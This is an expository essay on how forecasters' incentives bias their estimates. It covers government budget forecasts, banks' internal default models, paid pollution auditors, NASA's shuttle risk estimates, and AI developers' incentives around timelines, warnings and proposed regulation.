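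Slippage is harder to rule out. A government that intends to obey the limit will plan a deficit just under 3 percent. If such governments often overspend, forecasts will bunch below the limit and outcomes won't, while private forecasters who doubt the plans will show no bunching. We therefore can't tell from the pattern whether governments were "planning to cheat", a phrase Frankel takes from the economist Roel Beetsma and colleagues, or planned to comply and failed. Either way, the limit changed the forecasts more than it changed the deficits. Any rule that depends on a forecast, including the risk thresholds in AI developers' safety policies, invites the same response.

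Private forecasts can provide an early warning of official optimism. Frankel and Schreger found that for every 1 percent of GDP by which a government was more optimistic than private forecasters, its one-year budget forecast proved too optimistic by an additional 0.93 percent. The private forecasters were therefore right about nearly all of the disagreement. At two years, the additional error was 0.61 percent. But disagreement explained only 18 percent of the variation in governments' one-year errors and 4 percent at two years, and it was better at identifying optimistic governments than at identifying the years in which a given government would be most wrong.

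### Chile's two panels

Chile has a budget rule too, but the ministers who must obey it don't make the estimates they would be most tempted to skew. Since 2000 the government has set a target for its structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if output and the price of copper, a major Chilean export, were at their long-run trends. It may run a bigger deficit than the target only when output or the copper price is below trend, and it must save the extra revenue when they are above trend.

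Suppose copper sells for $3 a pound and brings the government $9 billion, and that this revenue is proportional to the price. If the long-run price is $2, about $3 billion of the revenue is temporary, and the government must save it. If ministers could declare $3 the long-run price, they could spend the full $9 billion. So in the middle of each year, two panels of experts make the estimates instead of government officials. One estimates how far the economy is from its trend, and the other estimates the medium-term price of copper. Frankel suggested strengthening this system with laws that protect panel members from dismissal, like those that protect the heads of independent central banks.

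The copper boom of 2003 to 2008 tested the rule severely. The government saved most of the windfall, and its poll ratings sank as voters demanded that it spend the money. When recession came in 2009, it had plenty to spend, and its popularity recovered within a year. Chile's official forecasts also had no optimistic bias. Its one-year-ahead forecasts were too low by an average of 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4 percent of GDP for the budget balance, and they did not become more optimistic in booms.

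Frankel credits the panels for this, but his figures for Chile cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels didn't exist for the first 23 of those years. Whatever kept the earlier forecasts cautious may have continued to do so after 2000. The boom may also explain some of the apparent caution, because an unexpected rise in the copper price makes almost any budget forecast look pessimistic. The government's saving is better evidence for the panels than the average forecast errors are, because a boom is when ministers have the most reason to call a high price permanent.

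Some other countries with good records also use outside forecasters. Frankel and Schreger suggest that independent forecasts may explain why Canada's government avoided optimism. Research they cite found that Dutch budget plans from 1958 to 2009 were unbiased on average. The Dutch case is more puzzling because an economics agency forecast growth but the finance ministry forecast revenue itself, and Frankel describes both forecasts as realistic. The research on Dutch plans partly attributes their record to a policy of planning budgets around the economy's long-run trend. That policy would reduce the temptation to spend the extra revenue from a boom, whoever made the forecast.

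### Britain hands over the forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) writes Britain's official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, usually twice a year. By law it must also assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2017) says the OBR publishes its forecasts in great detail to let readers check that they reflect professional judgment and not "politically motivated wishful thinking", and because forecasters are more careful in their judgments when they will have to defend each one in public.

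Whether the OBR forecasts better than the Treasury did depends on how one treats the pandemic. *The OBR's forecast performance* (Atkins, 2023) found that the OBR's average misses were larger than the Treasury's at every horizon, because the pandemic did huge and unforeseeable damage to output and borrowing. Yet a government answer to a parliamentary question (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the HM Treasury*) cites the OBR's study as evidence that the OBR's GDP and borrowing forecasts have "typically been more accurate" than the Treasury's. Both can be true. If nine forecasts miss by 1 and a tenth misses by 20, the average miss is 2.9. A rival who always misses by 2 has a smaller average miss but is less accurate nine times out of ten.

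The pandemic may not account for all of the OBR's forecasting problems. In the OBR's early years, the journalist Conway had already written in *OBR* that its record of forecasting growth was "considerably worse" than the Treasury's over the previous 20 years.

An independent forecaster's main job is to remove bias. *Chancellors’ responses to economic news*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, finds that UK government borrowing has exceeded the median forecast about three-quarters of the time since 1982–83. The 2010s were one of the most optimistic periods, even though the independent Office for Budget Responsibility made the forecasts for nearly all of that decade.

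The OBR's latest *Forecast evaluation report* (June 2026) covers the financial year 2024–25. In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion that year. The government borrowed £152 billion, and the £65 billion gap is about 2 percent of GDP.

The report's summary attributes the misses largely to the energy-price shock of 2022 and the policies that followed it. In its detailed figures for the one-year forecast, however, most of the miss, about £39 billion, falls into a residual category that includes flaws in the OBR's models, its own judgments and accounting adjustments that it failed to predict. Later policy decisions added about £26 billion to spending. Surprises in the economy raised spending by £18 billion and receipts by £20 billion, so the two nearly cancelled out. The OBR publishes this breakdown, a real advantage of the British system, so readers can check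 its explanation of what went wrong.

The report also compares the OBR with outside forecasters. These are the forecasts that each made in early 2023 for the following year:

| | OBR | Outside average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2024 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Inflation, 2024 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Government borrowing, 2024–25 (% of GDP) | 2.9% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

The OBR did much worse than the outsiders on growth and inflation. It says the two errors are connected, because it expected inflation to fade quickly and so missed the damage that persistent inflation and higher interest rates would do to growth. A year later the OBR had the better growth forecast, 0.8 percent against the outsiders' 0.3, so a single comparison is weak evidence of who is more skilled. The borrowing forecasts are more informative, because both groups underestimated borrowing by more than 2 percent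 of GDP. Later policy decisions, which neither could have known about, account for part of that error.

### Waiting for productivity to recover

The OBR's most persistent mistake concerns productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour. British productivity growth fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, and the OBR kept expecting it to recover. *Trend setters*, a report by the British think tank Resolution Foundation, describes repeated disappointments followed by mostly downward revisions. The largest revision came in November 2017, when the OBR cut its forecast of trend productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points.

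Schomberg reported for Reuters in July 2025 that the OBR had also overestimated annual growth, by an average of 0.7 percentage points, in its forecasts five years ahead. Its forecasts one year ahead were too pessimistic by 0.4 points, according to extracts from its evaluation published by MNI, a financial news service.

The OBR's evaluation found that other British forecasters had also been too pessimistic about the near term and too optimistic about the medium term. By the stake test, that points to a shared model rather than political influence, even though optimism about later years is convenient for a government whose budget rules apply to those years. Forecasters had decades of fairly steady productivity growth to learn from, and each weak year could have been more bad luck before a return to normal. Giving the forecast to an independent body removes ministers' reason to prefer the hopeful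 reading, but the new forecaster still has to learn from the same history.

By 2025, however, most other forecasters, including the Bank of England, no longer fully shared the OBR's optimism. The OBR still assumed medium-term productivity growth of around 1.25 percent a year, well above their figures. Growth since the pandemic had been about 0.1 percent. The OBR may have hesitated to lower its assumption because of the effect on the budget. An economist at the bank JP Morgan told Reuters that a cut of 0.1 to 0.2 points in the economy's potential growth could cost the government £9 billion to £18 billion a year, while the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, had a margin of just under £10 billion against her budget rules. There is no direct evidence that this delayed the change, but even a forecaster without any political loyalty might want to be very sure before upsetting a budget.

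The OBR made the cut in November 2025. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the OBR expected trend productivity growth of 0.7 percent in 2026, rising to 1.0 percent in 2030. It was still forecasting a recovery, but a much smaller one. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) lowered its forecast of average economic growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1.5 percent a year. Before any new policies, this hurt the budget less than the JP Morgan estimate implied. The OBR also expected higher wages and prices, which together with frozen income-tax thresholds raised its forecast of tax receipts for 2029–30 by £16 billion.

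### What outsiders inherit

Outsiders can also inherit a government's optimism, as Merola and Pérez found in European forecasts for election years. They divide an outsider's error into three parts:

- ordinary technical error, which government forecasters also make;
- error from not knowing what the government knows, for example about spending already under way;
- the political slant in the government's own forecast.

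An outsider that ignores the government's forecast avoids the slant but misses the private information. If it stays close to that forecast, it gets both. In their model, the European Commission can penalise a government for departing from a forecast that uses only public information. The penalty determines how much weight the government gives to that public-information forecast, and the best weight is

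w = S / (S + I),

where S is the variance of the political slant (how much it changes from case to case) and I is the variance of the error from missing information. If the slant typically varies by 1 percent of GDP and the missing information by 0.5 percent, then w = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the public-information forecast should get 80 percent of the weight. If the missing information mattered twice as much as the slant, the weight would fall to 20 percent. A perfectly constant slant has no variance and would get no weight at all, because the Commission could simply subtract it.

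In the actual forecasts, deficits in election years exceeded predictions by an extra 0.44 percent of GDP on average across governments, the Commission and the OECD. The effect was significantly larger for governments, so the outside forecasters seem to have adopted only part of the governments' optimism. The outsiders were more independent in good times than in bad. Merola and Pérez suggest that governments guard their private information more closely when things go badly, which makes it harder for outsiders to separate that information from spin.

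A simpler possible explanation for the election effect is that governments spend more before an election than they have announced, which would surprise even an outsider that had ignored their forecasts. But elections happen often enough for an outsider to learn to expect this. The results also may not apply to national bodies like the OBR, because the Commission and the OECD answer to their member governments and discuss forecasts with them in advance.

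The OBR depends on government information too. For its November 2025 forecast, it commissioned detailed tax and spending forecasts from government departments, questioned the officials who made them and often asked for changes. It reports that it received everything it requested and that ministers did not pressure it. That is its own account, but it also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers.

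However, the OBR has to base its central forecast on the government's stated policy, even if that policy is unlikely to last. Its March 2023 forecast counted on fuel-duty revenue that the government later gave up by freezing the duty, at an estimated cost of £3.1 billion in 2024–25. Frankel notes that American politicians have exploited the same weakness by giving tax cuts expiry dates that they openly planned to cancel. This forced the Congressional Budget Office to project a smaller loss of revenue, just as it had to assume unchanged policy when it projected the vanished surplus of 2001.

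Promises about later years also mattered in the British budget of November 2025. The OBR's new forecast, before any policy changes, cut the government's margin against its main budget rule from £10 billion to £4 billion. The government couldn't respond by forecasting more growth, as a finance ministry that controlled its own forecast could have. Instead, it announced policies that raised the margin to £22 billion. The OBR calculated that those policies would increase borrowing by an average of £5 billion a year for three years, then reduce it by £13 billion a year for the next two. The rule applied to 2029–30, the first year in which the policies were expected to reduce borrowing.

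## What happens when a firm estimates its own risks?

Pension returns and budget balances are amounts of money, so each year's outcome shows how far off the forecast was. Some organizations must instead estimate the probability that something will go wrong, such as a borrower defaulting on a bank loan or a space agency's rocket failing. These organizations often gain from a low estimate, because a high one may require them to raise money from shareholders or delay a launch.

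### How a default estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank pays for its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with shareholders' money, which regulators call capital. Shareholders take the first losses when loans go bad, so more capital makes the bank safer for everyone else. Banks usually prefer to hold less, so international standards set a minimum. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* puts it at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, before extra buffers. If a €100 loan has a risk weight of 50 percent, it counts as €50 and the bank needs €4 of capital.

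Under the original rules, from 1988, an ordinary corporate loan had a risk weight of 100 percent, so €100 of lending required €8 of capital however risky the borrower was. That gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who paid more interest but whose loans required no more capital. A reform that took effect in 2007 let banks use their own models instead, once a supervisor had approved them. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and the regulators' formula turns this estimate into a risk weight. The table shows what the formula gives for an unsecured €100 loan to a large company, using figures from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

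| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | about 24% | €1.90 |
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 |

The weight rises steeply at low estimates of risk and then flattens, so a small change in the estimate for a very safe borrower makes a big difference to the capital required.

### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Germany phased in the new system, which allowed an unusually good version of the stake test. Forty-five large banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. The same banks also estimated defaults on loans that still had fixed weights, where the estimate did not affect their capital. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans, including only loans of at least €1.5 million.

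| Year | Model-based loans: predicted defaults | Actual | Fixed-weight loans: predicted defaults | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Over the five years, the banks predicted that 1.76 percent of the model-based loans would default, and 2.59 percent did. They underestimated defaults on these loans every year. On the fixed-weight loans, they slightly overestimated defaults. The recession of 2008 and 2009 doesn't explain the difference, since it hit both groups of loans and the underestimates continued through the recovery.

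The two groups contained different borrowers, so the researchers also looked at companies that had loans from two of these banks at once, one under each system. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew the model-based loans were riskier than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8 percent on these loans and 7.9 percent on the others, although they had estimated that the model-based loans were safer. The gap also appeared between loans to the same company in the same year. Outsiders rarely get such evidence of private expectations, but it is weaker than the evidence on defaults. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and the same-company comparison uses only 1,677 observations,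 compared with about 50,000 for the default estimates.

Banks' estimates got worse for new loans, but banks don't seem to have rewritten their old ones. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate hardly changed. By 2009, the estimates for model-based loans made in the year after the reform had understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the estimates for those made in the year before it. A supervisor would easily notice a sudden cut to thousands of existing estimates, but not that a loan officer had left out a bad impression of a new borrower's management, which lowers the estimate without changing the approved model.

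Behn and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation, similar to the selection effect in road building. If several banks assess a company, the one with the most optimistic estimate needs the least capital and can offer the best terms. That bank makes the loan, and only its estimate enters the records. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but a bank that sincerely thought a borrower unusually safe would have little reason to charge it more.

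Selection also complicates their most striking figure. Among the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default and 0.53 percent did, almost nine times as many. Sorting loans by the bank's own estimate would produce some of this gap even if every error were random, because the lowest estimates are more likely to be too low. The capital shortfall is the same whatever the cause. By the researchers' rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. The loans that looked safest accounted for €24.4 billion of the €34.7 billion difference.

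### Fifteen banks, one borrower

American regulators collect data that allow an even more direct comparison. When several banks share one large loan, the biggest each report their own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013 to measure how far each estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's 69 percent above it.

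Banks with less capital reported lower risk. These banks gain most from a low estimate because they are closest to the regulatory minimum. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7 percent. Behn and colleagues found the same tendency in Germany.

Banks with little capital may also be more relaxed about risk, which would explain both their thin capital and their low estimates. Plosser and Santos tested this by comparing each bank's whole portfolio with its own portfolio at other times, and lower capital still went with lower estimates. The link was weaker for borrowers with publicly traded shares, where plenty of outside information limits a bank's discretion. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, as if the banks had set rates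 using information they left out of their reports. The study can't show which banks were right, because it compares their estimates with one another and not with actual defaults.

The two studies reach different conclusions about which loans most tempt banks to understate risk. In Germany the understatement was greatest for the safest borrowers, and Behn and colleagues point out that a small cut to a low estimate saves a lot of capital. In the American data the link between low capital and low estimates was strongest for risky borrowers, and Plosser and Santos note that a high estimate needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Both points about the capital formula are correct. But if the formula's shape can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of motive. Comparisons of the same borrower across banks are better evidence.

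### A limit on what the model can save

The regulators responded in part by limiting how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Under this "output floor", a bank adds up its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the regulators' standard weights. It must then use the total from its models or 72.5 percent of the standard total, whichever is higher.

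In an example from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 by its own models and 140 by the standard method. The bank must use at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure, or 101.5, so its minimum capital, at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, rises from about 6.1 to 8.1. If the bank made its models more optimistic and lowered its own total to 60, it would still need 8.1.

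Such a floor would have greatly raised the capital required for the German loans that looked safest. A €100 unsecured loan needed €8 of capital under the fixed weight, so the floor for a bank with only such loans would have been €5.80 per €100. The banks' own estimates implied €1.90, and the actual default rate implied €6.10.

A bank whose own total is above the floor can still gain by lowering its estimates toward the floor. The floor also applies to the bank's total rather than to each model. In the committee's example, one class of loans counts as 5 under the bank's model and 32 under the standard method. If the bank had used standard weights for everything else, its total would be 113, which is above the floor of 101.5, so the floor would have no effect on that one very low figure.

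The floor also requires the same capital from a bank with an overly optimistic model as from one that really does hold safe loans. Once a bank is at the floor, it can swap safe borrowers for risky ones with the same standard weight without needing more capital, an old problem that internal models were meant to solve. Countries can also allow only the standard methods, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision still counts them as complying with its rules.

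The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international timetable phases the floor in over five years, from 50 percent in January 2023 to 65 percent in 2026 and 72.5 percent in January 2028. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* that the floor would raise requirements for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6 percent at the end of 2021.

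### Paying auditors to tell the truth

A floor limits the damage from a low estimate but doesn't show whether the estimate is wrong. A regulator can require an outside audit to check. However, if the firm chooses and pays the auditor, as is usual in accounting and possible for evaluators of AI systems, the auditor has a reason to please the firm.

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. The plants hired the auditors, but an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose its license for filing false reports. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

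Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
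- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

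Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit, but the rechecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the rechecks. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

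Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old system, and about 5 percent under the new one. Plants running their pollution controls only on the day of the audit probably doesn't explain much of the original gap between reported and actual pollution, because plants knew the date in advance under both systems and the gap nearly disappeared under the new one. The improvement also didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, since audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one.

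The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts but often remained over the limit. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

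The average reduction depends partly on a few plants that were very dirty under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings lowers the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had bad records and their other readings were high too.

The plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the rechecks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Each measure may also depend on the others to work. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract business even with rechecks, and a randomly assigned auditor who earned too little to take measurements might still invent them. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations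 just as the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else that changed that year may explain the rise.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

Nobody can repeat a space launch to see how often it kills the crew, the way an engineering college can repeat a pollution reading within days. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the risk from within NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch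 a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Launch records gave good reason to doubt the managers' figure before the accident. The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel booster rockets, and the range safety officer had studied earlier rockets of that type and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

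Even if only the two boosters could fail, a shuttle risk of 1 in 100,000 would require each to fail no more than once in 200,000 flights. That failure rate is 4,000 times lower than a mature rocket's. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. It is reasonable to expect more care with a crew aboard, but the officials gave no evidence that care could reduce the failure rate 4,000-fold.

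The estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The people with the most to gain from the shuttle looking reliable gave the lowest risk estimates, though four estimates are too few to prove a pattern. Feynman made a rough check using the engines' history. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, with about 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission. If engineers had fixed all the known faults and only one unexpected serious failure occurred in the next 250,000 seconds, the rate would be one in 500 engine-missions,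 already 200 times the managers' figure.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' number. They may have wanted to assure the government of success in order to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed it because they barely communicated with their own engineers. The first explanation is deliberate misstatement and the second is wishful thinking, and he did not claim to know which was right.

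### When disasters are too rare to keep score

The shuttle's flight record before the Challenger accident could hardly have settled the argument. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. The chance of that was 79 percent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right and almost 100 percent if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, so the record favored the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. Strong evidence came only with the loss of the next flight, which favored the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000.

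It would take about 300 flights without a loss to rule out a 1 in 100 risk per flight with the usual 95 percent confidence, and about 300,000 to rule out a 1 in 100,000 risk. The shuttles flew 135 times in 30 years and lost two crews.

Banks have a milder form of this problem with their safest borrowers. Suppose a bank has 100 such borrowers and estimates each one's chance of default at 0.06 percent a year, when the true figure is 0.53 percent. Even at the true rate, the bank would see no defaults in more than half of all years, assuming the companies fail independently. A supervisor checking the bank's model would have almost no evidence to judge it by. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because they pooled five years of data from 45 banks. The supervisors had to examine hundreds of models one at a time, and they didn't see the interest rates.

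With so few outcomes, a checker has to examine what went into the estimate. For the shuttle, that meant the record of similar rockets, tests of individual parts, and signs of trouble on flights that had ended well. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, which were not designed to erode. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion was only a third as deep as it had been when a seal failed in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

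A checker can also look for changes in the definition of failure. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade in an engine as a failure. NASA at first followed a similar rule, but after cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, it argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. Anyone who compared the two rules could have spotted the change without waiting for an accident.

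The shuttle's software developers did much better. A separate group tested each new version of the flight programs the way a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious, even though no one had been harmed. The testers had found only about six such errors, but the developers could study the cause of each one without waiting for a disaster. Feynman considered the system excellent and warned against management's suggestions to cut back the expensive tests.

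Checking inputs has its own weaknesses. The German banks' bias probably came from inputs that supervisors could not easily verify, namely judgments about new borrowers. A list of known faults also leaves out the unknown ones, so Feynman allowed for a surprise even after the engineers had fixed everything they had found. Good tests and honest records might support an estimate of 1 in 300, but they can rarely support 1 in 100,000, because the chance that the analysis has missed something important is usually much larger than that.

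## Which way do AI developers' incentives push?

AI developers' estimates are harder to correct for bias than a bank's, because which estimate benefits a developer depends on the audience. A bank gains from a low default estimate whoever reads it, so a supervisor knows which way to correct it. But a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon may attract an investor and alarm a legislator, and a company may want its future systems to sound dangerous and its current one to sound safe.

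### What an early date brings in

The clearest gain from a short timeline is capital. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That summer Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley that revenues from AI "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far". In Sekhon's view, recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself) would justify them. Sekhon called it a "key part of the investment thesis" and expected it within the next couple of years, according to *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, a newsletter from The Information. At the same event, another DeepMind researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI thought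 it might come by 2027 or 2028.

The date matters because investors want to be paid for waiting. If they put in $200 billion and want 15 percent a year, the payoff has to be about $265 billion after two years or about $810 billion after ten. The same project can look sensible or hopeless depending on the timeline, much as a pension debt shrinks when the sponsor assumes a higher return. Smaller companies raise money on the same prospect. Recursive, a start-up working on self-improving AI, recently raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026).

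An early date also gives researchers a reason to join now instead of in five years, and gives politicians a reason to listen to the people building the technology.

Developers have several reasons not to name too early a date. If the date passes and nothing happens, the company loses credibility, though vague wording like "probably within a couple of years" makes a miss easier to excuse. An early date can also bring regulation, because legislators have less reason to wait. And a company that has predicted a dangerous ability for next year will find it harder to argue in court that the damage was unforeseeable. But the money an early date attracts arrives at once, while most of these consequences come later, if at all. Company pension sponsors also stood to gain immediately and lose later.

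Critics of short timelines made a large part of this argument as early as 2019. They argued that funding and prestige were pushing the whole field toward early dates, and that secrecy about the reasoning kept outsiders from checking it. There were two good replies. First, many people with short timelines worked at nonprofits and had no shares to sell (though others pointed out that nonprofits and universities sell advice, which is more valuable when a new technology is dangerous). Second, many AI researchers had reasons to prefer late dates. They remembered the "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and a long timeline sounded more scientific.

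The most damaging reply was that someone could have written an equally persuasive account of the pressures to forecast late dates. Listing the incentives on one side doesn't show which side's incentives are stronger, and incentives don't determine whether a forecast is right. About six years later, one participant in that debate admitted they had badly underrated AI's practical impact, and said the enthusiasts had been right about the direction, whatever their motives.

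Incentives have probably shifted toward early dates since 2019, at least for companies, which need them to justify spending as much as $200 billion a year ahead of their revenue. Professors may still prefer late dates if they fear another AI winter.

### Two readings of a warning

There is an obvious reason to suspect that AI developers' risk estimates are too low. A developer that judges its new model too dangerous to release can't sell it, and a low risk rating reassures customers and regulators. NASA's managers were in a similar position when they put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

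Yet AI developers also warn the public about AI, while airlines rarely warn about flying. The cynical explanation is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it seem powerful and makes the company seem responsible. The Associated Press examined this idea in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, September 2026). The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had recently declared their models dangerous and called for regulation and independent tests before release. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, shortly before American elections and the companies' stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing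 harms, such as the use of AI in war.

Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That is a fair reply to the charge about timing, because the listing can't explain warnings made long before it. However, a young company needs investors long before it goes public. OpenAI answered that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

In one fortnight around June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential paperwork to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that warn, release models and raise money all year round will often do all three in the same fortnight.

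The argument about rules is stronger. All three of the best-known developers have proposed some form of oversight for the most powerful models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans:

- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, with reviews that start out voluntary.
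- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

Large companies can bear such rules more easily than small ones. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with $100 million. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the biggest firms. They make the same charge about "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and would gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) explains. Amodei argues, correctly, that a developer can't withdraw or repair an open model after releasing it, but the argument also benefits Anthropic.

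Some of the plans are less convenient than others for the people proposing them. The agency Amodei proposes could block Anthropic's own releases, while a voluntary review would bind no one. His proposal would therefore be better evidence of real worry if it were likely to become law soon. But President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and a developer risks little by asking for a strict law that the president opposes.

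Alarm about AI can also have consequences that a company can't control. After one researcher's warning in September 2026, Rozen reported for Reuters that American lawmakers were calling for new rules, including some who rarely take a forceful part in AI debates. A company that raised alarm only as advertising would be taking a considerable risk.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different risks. The warnings are mostly about future systems, the industry as a whole or other developers' models, while the reassuring ratings are about the model a company wants to sell now. A developer can gain from a high estimate of the first kind of risk and a low estimate of the second, so a reader who treats both as "the company's view of AI risk" will correct at least one in the wrong direction.

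### Statements that cost their author something

What people say or do is good evidence of a belief if they would be much less likely to say or do it without that belief. Suppose a company would publish a warning with 80 percent probability if it thought its systems were dangerous and 60 percent if it didn't, because the warning helps sales either way. The warning is then weak evidence of sincere worry, since it is only a third more likely if the company is worried. Now suppose an employee who would lose a lot of money by resigning has a 5 percent chance of resigning in protest if frightened and a 0.5 percent chance if not. The resignation is much stronger evidence, since it is ten times as likely if the employee is frightened.

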